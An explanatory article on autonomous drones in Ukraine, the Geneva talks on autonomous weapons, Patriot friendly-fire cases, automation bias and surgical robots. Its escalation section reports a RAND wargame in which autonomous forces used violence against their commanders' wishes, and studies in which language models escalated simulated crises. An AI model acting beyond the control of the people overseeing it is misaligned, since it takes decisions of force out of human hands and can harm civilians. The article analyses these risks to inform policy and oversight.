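A pilot steers an ordinary drone and receives its video by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the video or control of the drone. Armies in Ukraine have tried several ways around this. A fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone cannot be jammed, but it adds weight and shortens the flight. A drone sent to fixed coordinates needs no link to its pilot, but it is useless against a truck that has moved. Onboard software that steers the drone also works without a link, can follow a moving target, and protects the pilots, whom both sides hunt.

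CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times as likely to succeed. If one in five piloted drones hits its target under heavy jamming, an army needs five drones per hit on average. Autonomous navigation would reduce that to fewer than two.

Most of that benefit, however, doesn't depend on letting software choose the target. A pilot can pick out a vehicle, lock on and let the drone finish by itself, which is how the standard Molniya works. This only works at short range. CSIS reports that onboard recognition can lock on from about one kilometre in combat, and from two in ideal conditions. If jamming starts five kilometres from the target, a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses its link more than three minutes before it could lock on, and the pilot won't see the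 target in time. An army that wants to hit moving vehicles that far inside the jamming must give up, control the drone by cable or let it choose the target. As jammers' range increases, armies face this choice with more targets.

Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, is more sceptical of full autonomy and says human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, according to Glavcom. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a drone with no link to its operator may also leave no operator logs or video, so nobody can easily check afterwards whether the attack was lawful. Investigators in San Francisco could establish what Cruise's robotaxi had done from the data it sent back, but those in Zaporizhzhia depended on an unencrypted computer, an oversight Russia can easily correct.

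### A good recogniser that is usually wrong

How often such a drone would attack the wrong thing depends as much on where it flies as on how good its software is. Suppose its recognition software catches 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 2% of everything else as military, and the drone flies over an area with 10,000 objects, 100 of them military.

- Of the 100 military objects, it flags 95.
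- Of the 9,900 others, it flags 198.

The drone has 293 candidates, and only 95 of them are military. In symbols, the probability that a flagged object is military is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.32$$

so the recogniser is right in about a third of its alarms. Nothing is wrong with the software. Civilian objects are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the real targets together.

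The same software gives very different results elsewhere:

| Share of objects that are military | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

A test range is close to the top row of the table, because testers put military vehicles there and keep everyone else away, while a city is near the bottom. A drone can therefore pass a properly run trial and still be wrong about most of what it flags in a place like Zaporizhzhia. Human supervisors who have worked at the front, where 98 alarms in 100 are right, may also have learned to approve them, and automation bias would make that habit hard to drop when the unit moves into a town.

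Catching more of the real targets barely makes the recogniser's alarms more reliable. If it found all 100 military objects, only 34% of its alarms would be right. To be right 95% of the time where one object in 100 is military, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.05%.

A second look would cut false alarms to 0.04%, and about 96% of double alarms would be correct, but only if the errors in the two looks were independent. The same condition applies to Waymo's remote assistants. Errors in successive images from one camera are not independent, because a tractor that resembles a gun carriage in one image will resemble it in the next 30. A different sensor, another angle or a person with a clear picture would add more than another image from the same camera.

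Not every false alarm would kill someone, since many of the wrongly flagged objects would be sheds or parked trailers. But correctly recognising an object does not make it a lawful target. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, may have been able to recognise propane tanks. Commanders must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and take precautions to reduce that harm, and a recognition score does not account for this judgment.

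### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have talked about these weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. Campaigners use a broad one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. As a result, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

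Under that definition, autonomous weapons are not new and need not use AI. According to TechRadar, Israel has fielded the Harpy since the 1990s. It is a loitering munition that finds and attacks radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Some air defence systems also qualify when their crews switch them to automatic.

At the other extreme, China proposed in 2018 that the term should cover only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that act without human intervention throughout, and that extend their abilities by learning as they operate. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A treaty that used this definition could ban the whole category without affecting any of the drones in Ukraine.

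The cases are easier to compare by what people settled in advance.

| Weapon | What people fixed | What the software chose | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radars as the type of target | Which radar to hit | Weapon in service since the 1990s |
| Standard Molniya | The target itself | Steering at the end | Study of a mass-produced drone |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | One petrol station and some types of object | Which object to hit | Ukrainian officials' analysis |
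| Ten-drone test | A stretch of the front | Anything it recognised | The maker's word |
| Swedish trial | Mission limits and ranking criteria | The vehicle it ranked highest | Company demonstration |

The weapons in every row except the second meet the broad definition, but they differ greatly in how tightly their targets are restricted. A Harpy could mistake few civilian objects for its target, because few transmit like an air defence radar. In the ten-drone test, the only limit on targets was the edge of the search area.

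The definition also determines which rules would apply to each weapon. Many supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest. The ban would cover the Bakhmut drones. It might not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, because its operators aimed it at an object and the people who died were next to that object. In that case, only the restrictions would apply, such as a rule against using these weapons where civilians are present. The details of the restrictions therefore matter at least as much as the ban.

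### The Geneva talks, 2014–2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

The states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and created a formal group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that existing humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. At the 2021 review conference, states could not agree to start negotiating. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft elements of a possible instrument by 2026, and left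 open whether it would be binding.

The group finished on 5 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the group concluded in its report that complying with the laws of war requires human judgment and control. But TechRadar reports that the United States and Russia had pressed for late changes, including to the section on human judgment and control. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

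The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Campaigners had asked for negotiations with a one-year limit. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio and television.

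The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). She acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

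Both are partly right. The convention's members have committed themselves for the first time to producing an instrument, whereas earlier mandates covered only discussion or elements of one. But the mandate imposes no duty on any army today. The states that objected to the word "negotiate" can object again to the text's contents, to making it binding and to adopting it. Russia and Ukraine are both testing these drones during the same two years.

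### The arguments over a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the laws of war, argues that autonomous weapons make it harder for commanders to judge before an attack what it will do to civilians. A commander using one doesn't know exactly what it will hit and has to guess how its software will react to unfamiliar surroundings. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. Since 2021 it has also proposed limits on other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, the area and length of an operation, and use near civilians.

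The base-rate table shows why limits of that kind would work. A rule that confines a drone to a small area, for a few minutes, where observers have just seen tanks and no civilians, moves it from the bottom of the table towards the top without any improvement in its software.

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots add that autonomous weapons make it harder to hold anyone accountable and may carry the biases of their training data into decisions about whom to kill. They also argue that a ban should come early, because armies will resist giving up weapons they already rely on. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

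The United States and Russia oppose binding rules. Their main argument, which some other states share, is that existing law is enough because it already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. The Zaporizhzhia case gives this argument some support, since states can condemn aiming a drone at a petrol station that serves the public without a new treaty.

Existing law works less well for an honest mistake. Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone to a lawful search area, and it destroys a bus. Nobody intended to hit civilians, and prosecutors usually have to show intent or recklessness to convict someone of a war crime. The engineers, the manufacturer and the commander can each blame one of the others. The law also doesn't specify how large a search area may be or how many false alarms are too many. American policy is similarly imprecise. It requires "appropriate levels of human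 judgment" over force but doesn't require a person to approve every target.

The United States also argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Some experts Kramer cites go further and would require AI in future weapons, because nothing checks what is below a falling artillery shell. This is a good argument against banning every weapon with onboard software. It's weaker against what most supporters of a treaty propose, which would still allow drones that finish an attack on a target chosen by a person, and those drones keep much of the precision.

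Russia's delegation said in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the main problem in discussing such weapons. If Ukraine's findings are correct, Russia now has a working example of its own, so that objection no longer holds.

In the Small Wars Journal article, Gerald Mako attributes the resistance of the United States, Russia and China to a wish to keep their flexibility and military edge. But he also doubts a total ban would hold, because adversaries could ignore or evade it. He would rather the United States promote international standards for testing and accountability, with a person still involved in any decision to kill.

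Compliance with a ban would be hard to check. A drone that follows a pilot's chosen target and one that picks its own can have the same body, camera and computer, and differ only in software that somebody can change in minutes. Counting drones would therefore not show whether an army was complying. The convention's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system either, and armies have largely respected it, but those lasers did not solve a military problem as pressing as jamming.

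Controlling the parts has not worked so far. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but told reporters that resellers offer it widely and that it cannot track each one. Ukraine's military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, with a manufacturing date of March 2025, three years after Western governments imposed sweeping export restrictions. CSIS counted 465 processors from Russian drones and found that American companies had made almost 57% of them.

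Supporters could also leave the convention and write a treaty without the states that object. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and judging by the 163 votes in October, enough of them might do so again. Such a treaty could include a real ban and might discourage manufacturers and allies of the states that stayed out, but it would not bind Russia or the United States. Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. Five of Russia's neighbours have since left the treaty because they no longer felt safe inside it.

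## Automated air defence and unintended escalation

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that detects incoming missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. Unlike the drone that came down in Zaporizhzhia, it had a crew watching a screen. Its software followed rules that engineers had written rather than learning from examples, so the case is weak evidence about modern AI models but much better evidence about supervising a machine that works fast and is nearly always right.

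### The Tornado and the Hornet

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado bomber that was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains how this happened.

The Patriot's computer compared the flight path and other features of each radar track with stored criteria for different threats. One such threat was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and would therefore be aimed at the battery itself. The criteria for it were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

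The computer also took into account whether an aircraft replied to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that a ground station sends and friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado's IFF system wasn't working, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They checked for an IFF reply and got none. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

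On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 Hornet that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that this time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

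### Why the crew did not catch the error

A person launched the missile that destroyed the Tornado, so a human was in the loop, but the crew had almost no information that the computer lacked. The symbol on the screen showed the computer's classification, which was already based partly on the missing IFF reply. Checking for a reply again could not reveal that the classification was wrong.

The crew lacked two other sources of information that might have helped them identify the Tornado. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see where other friendly aircraft were flying. The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning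 that it was isolated in this way, not that a machine was firing by itself. It thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a fuller view of air traffic.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. And if the track had been a real missile, a crew that waited might have been killed.

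A little algebra shows how much a crew's approval is worth. Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm is a real missile, $v$ the share of false alarms that the crew stops and $w$ the share of real missiles that it stops by mistake. Among the alarms that the crew lets through, the odds of a real missile are

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-w}{1-v}$$

The first fraction is the odds that an alarm is real before the crew reviews it. If the crew knows only what the computer displays, it cannot tell real missiles from false alarms, so $v = w$, the second fraction is 1, and the crew's approval does not improve the odds. Suppose instead that a data link to headquarters lets the crew reject 90% of false alarms while wrongly rejecting 5% of real missiles. The odds become 9.5 times better. These figures are invented, but they show that the benefit comes from the extra information. Without it, the crew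 would do no better even with ten minutes to decide.

Errors were also too rare for crews to learn from. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units. If every unit could have observed every flight, there were about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and two ended in a shoot-down. The true number was lower because no unit could see the whole theatre, but the board still put it in the millions. Nearly every crew could have trusted the computer completely throughout the war without shooting down a friendly aircraft.

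### Evidence on automation bias

Psychologists had measured this kind of trust before the war. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the experimenters told them that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while those working without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

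The Patriot crew was in a worse position than those students, who had correct readings in front of them. But the students were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so the percentages cannot be applied to a missile crew. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) came closer to the military task by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew most did so less. This gives some support to training as a remedy, though knowing how a system fails would not have shown the crew in Kuwait where friendly aircraft were.

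### What the automation was for

The best argument for the Patriot's design is that it did its main job. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas it was protecting, and crews engaged them all. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board also wrote that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. People cannot examine many tracks one by one when each missile is minutes or less from its target.

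Crews can also wrongly veto shots at real missiles. If they do so 5% of the time, the chance of letting through at least one missile out of nine is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. In 2003 commanders feared that some of the missiles carried chemical warheads.

Nine Iraqi missiles arrived over 30 days in airspace that coalition aircraft crossed 41,000 times, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The army was using a system designed for heavy missile attack in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for protected return routes for aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF, which was already well known to perform poorly in exercises.

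This advice would be hard to follow in the future wars the board expected, where missiles and aircraft would come at the same time and crews would have to exercise more control just when they were busiest. One compromise is to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require outside confirmation for anything that might be an aircraft. That would have helped the Tornado more than the Hornet, because the computer misclassified the Hornet as a ballistic missile.

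The British inquiry thought engineers should have based the classification criteria on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would have reduced false alarms without adding to the crew's work, though the system might have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

### When both sides react automatically

In the third Patriot incident, a Patriot battery's radar tracked an aircraft, and the pilot attacked the radar. The battery and the aircraft belonged to the same coalition, so the fighting went no further. If they had been enemies, the battery's commanders might have fired back.

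Writers on this danger distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental if nobody meant to take the first step, as when a battery fires by mistake. It is inadvertent if one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the action as a serious provocation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* sets out the argument that fast autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation and rivals could stumble into a "flash war". The term recalls flash crashes, in which trading programs reacting to one another have driven down share prices within minutes.

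Suppose that each automatic shot provokes $r$ automatic shots in reply, on average. One mistaken shot then leads to an expected total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

shots if $r$ is below 1. That is two shots when $r$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Once $r$ reaches 1 the expected total has no limit, and the exchange may go on until people stop it or the weapons run out. A person who can decline to return fire lowers $r$, but only if the system waits for that decision.

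*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by the research organisation RAND. People played the United States, China, Japan and other countries in a future confrontation in East Asia, with autonomous forces on both sides. Players switched their forces to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. Some of those forces then used violence in a situation nobody had foreseen, against the wishes of the people in charge. The researchers concluded that the machines' speed had led to inadvertent escalation.

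Events before the shooting may matter more than the speed of the automated systems. A commander who delegates decisions to machines to look determined gives up the ability to hold back when restraint is most useful. The adversary may not even know whether the forces are set to act automatically.

Still, this was one game, and its outcome depended on the players and on its designers' assumptions about how machines would respond. Even if such a crisis escalated in only one of every 20 games, there would be a 5% chance of seeing escalation in the first. The game is good evidence that this chain of events is possible, but almost no evidence of how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended gaming more scenarios and suggested learning from past cases in which autonomous systems had hit friendly or civilian targets.

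Unmanned forces can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. However, people made that decision over several hours, so it is weak evidence of how two automated forces would act within seconds.

Newer studies mostly examine language models in the role of a leader or adviser. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models, now several generations old, made choices that broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling the models to play pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a reason to doubt that they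 were simulating people at all.

Results from more recent games differ on why models escalate. In a study by the war scholar Kenneth Payne, models had set goals and chose from a menu of moves. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes games without specified goals, in which players could propose any move. Its results suggest that the models escalate because of the objectives they receive, not because of a general disposition to escalate. An alternative explanation is that their training texts contain far more reasoning about escalating than about backing down. The article covered three cases with a few runs of each, which is too little evidence to settle the question. The cause matters because a commander can rewrite an objective much more easily than a developer can retrain a model.

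It can be hard to establish what part AI played in a deadly mistake. In February 2026, a US strike in Iran hit a girls' school that the military had mistaken for a military target, killing more than 100 people, dozens of them children. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says* reports that planners had used an AI targeting system, but the United States had not released its findings by November. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declined to discuss the strike but said that the military still relied more on human-led intelligence work than on AI to develop targets. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the system suggested the school as a target, failed to flag it as a school or had no bearing on the mistake.

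### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revised policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), contains the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" that came up in the Geneva dispute. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, provided that they do not select people as targets. A Patriot battery guarding a base could qualify. The exemption makes sense given the time pressure, but it makes the review lightest for the kind of weapon whose supervision failed in 2003.

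On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was due by 3 September, but the most recent public text appears to be the 2023 version.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The Patriot crew could do both in principle. A stricter definition would specify how much time the operator must have and what information the operator must receive from outside the system.

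A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to the defence secretary that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire. Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, can be stopped and resist manipulation. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allies or local civilians so that the host country would close its bases to American forces, a danger the Patriot inquiries had no reason to consider.

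The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 posts as of February 2026, according to a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Of 64 planned measures, 29 were incomplete in April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The office covers AI throughout the department, so these figures do not measure how well it reviews weapons. The department has said little about how it applies its directive on autonomous weapons to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

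According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people also routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can cause dangerous oversights when forces deploy a weapon. "Semi-autonomous" usually means that a person has selected the target, and "operator-supervised" usually means that a person can stop a machine that selects its own.

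### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. His words leave the scope of the agreement unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to launching a "major military operation". If the agreement covers only major operations, a battery could still fire automatically at an aircraft, which might start an unintended exchange of fire.

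China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

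An oral understanding may still help, since officials on both sides could invoke it in a crisis. But a promise of human involvement would not have saved the Tornado, because the people who shot it down were involved from start to finish. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start, widen or prolong a war, and that governments should work them out before one happens.

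## Surgical robots

Most surgical robots make few decisions on their own. A surgeon at the console of a da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, controls every movement of its instruments, whereas the Patriot crew approved a classification that a computer had made. Most of the injuries that have drawn attention to AI in operating rooms involve a different kind of device, which shows surgeons where their instruments are but does not move anything.

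### Five levels of surgical autonomy

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records from 2015 to 2023 from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They found 49 surgical robots and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 below follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

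| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only as the surgeon directs | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preset actions for one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs complete procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

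One of the three level 3 robots, the TSolution One, cuts bone in knee and hip surgery. Its software plans the surgery around the patient's anatomy, the surgeon reviews the plan, and the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Of the other two, one positions a needle guide for prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants.

These levels do not match the ones for cars, and researchers disagree on how to apply them. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the laser follows a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set it up. Whether a level 4 robot is already in use therefore depends on whether following an approved plan counts as high autonomy. A robot's level is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is, since a level 3 robot that harvests hair can do less damage than a level 1 robot near a major artery.

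Recent clearances have changed little. In November 2026 the FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo, which a surgeon steers from a console, for general abdominal surgery, according to *Medtronic Aktie* (2026), a German investor report. Tomorrow's World Today's *New Robotic Surgical System Targets Soft Tissue Procedures* reports that the FDA has also authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, which has four arms built into the operating table. A surgeon also controls Ottava from a console, so both robots belong at level 1.

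### The gallbladder experiment

Laboratory robots make many more decisions themselves. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that performed one phase of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the animals' bodies. It succeeded on all eight without anyone correcting it. The robot had to place three clips on each of two tubes, usually the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it, and then cut between the clips.

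The team, mostly from Johns Hopkins University, divided the work between two AI models. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains that every three seconds the first model processed the five latest images from the camera inside the surgical area. It then produced three outputs:

- the next step, in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a flag for whether the robot needed to correct something
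- a correction, also in words, such as moving the right arm to the right

The flag determined whether the second model received the next step or the correction. That model used the instruction and images from the main camera and the instrument cameras to generate about two seconds of movement. The design resembles a vision-language-action model, but the team trained it for a single phase of one operation. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can read what the robot is about to do and override it by speaking.

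The models learned by copying people. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data as more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, divided into 17 tasks. Some demonstrations began with the instruments deliberately in the wrong place, so that the models would also learn to recover. In a video on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), the robot aims a clip at both tubes at once, and the planning model redirects it to one.

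Recovery matters because small errors add up over a long procedure. The planning model chose the correct next step 97% of the time. If the robot had made only one such choice per task, and any wrong choice had ruined the operation, its chance of completing all 17 tasks would have been

$$0.97^{17} \approx 0.60$$

and its chance of doing so eight times in a row would have been under 2%. If it could recover from nine errors in ten, the chance of finishing one operation would rise to about 95%. The real robot made many more choices than 17, and some of the "errors" were probably harmless, such as moving to the next task a moment early. Even so, the arithmetic helps explain how an imperfect planner could complete every operation. The same reasoning does not apply to cutting, because a robot can try again after a missed grasp but not after cutting the wrong tube.

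Eight successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The conditions were also easier than in a real operation. People loaded the clips and changed the tools. There was no bleeding or breathing, though the robot coped with red dye that imitated blood. For the training data, people had already dissected the tissue to expose the two tubes, and they left out about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A surgeon can't leave out patients like that, and deciding what to cut is hardest in their cases. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

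By September 2026 another team had let a trained model operate on living animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that the model completed an appendix removal in three of four rabbits. It controlled the instruments for 14.7 to 34.2 seconds in each and activated a cauterising tool, which cuts or seals tissue with heat from an electric current.

In the fourth rabbit, an arm was in an awkward position when the model was due to take over. A separate program that enforces limits on the robot's joints stopped the robot before the model had moved anything. The failure was therefore safe, and it supports putting a simple written rule between a trained model and a patient. But a joint limit only detects a badly placed arm, so it would not prevent the robot from cutting the wrong tissue with its arm in an acceptable position.

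*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, cites earlier work that found that almost all research on AI during robotic surgery was preclinical. That work found no human trials of robots trained by reinforcement learning.

### Injuries reported with AI guidance

Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reprints in full a February 2026 Reuters investigation of AI in medical devices. Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, the system's distributor and then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added a machine-learning program. The program identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

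TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Over the next four years, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

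Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device. One suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it, and that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify either claim.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. Integra said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury.

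If the allegations are true, the AI caused harm by misleading the surgeon, rather than by a robot cutting in the wrong place by itself. Still, the surgeon's presence may offer less protection than it seems to. A surgeon who uses a display to locate an instrument near a hidden artery may have no quick way to check the display, and automation bias makes people less likely to try.

### What adverse-event reports can prove

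An adverse-event report records that someone told the FDA about a problem. Investigators can use several similar reports to find a fault that a single hospital would miss. But the reports often lack detail, several may describe the same incident, and the FDA warns that reports alone cannot establish blame.

Nor do they give a rate. The expected number of reports is

$$R = N \times h \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of operations with the device, $h$ is the chance of a problem in each one and $s$ is the share of problems that someone reports. TruDi went from fewer than three reports a year to about 25, a ninefold rise. If hospitals used it three times as often after 2021 and staff became twice as likely to report problems, $h$ would have risen by only about half. If neither had changed, $h$ would have risen ninefold. The reports contain neither $N$ nor $s$, so they cannot settle which is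 closer to the truth.

There were at least 16 reports that the AI in Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 itself and concluded that the device had missed an event in only one case, and that some of the other reports came from problems with displaying data. The company declined to explain each incident fully.

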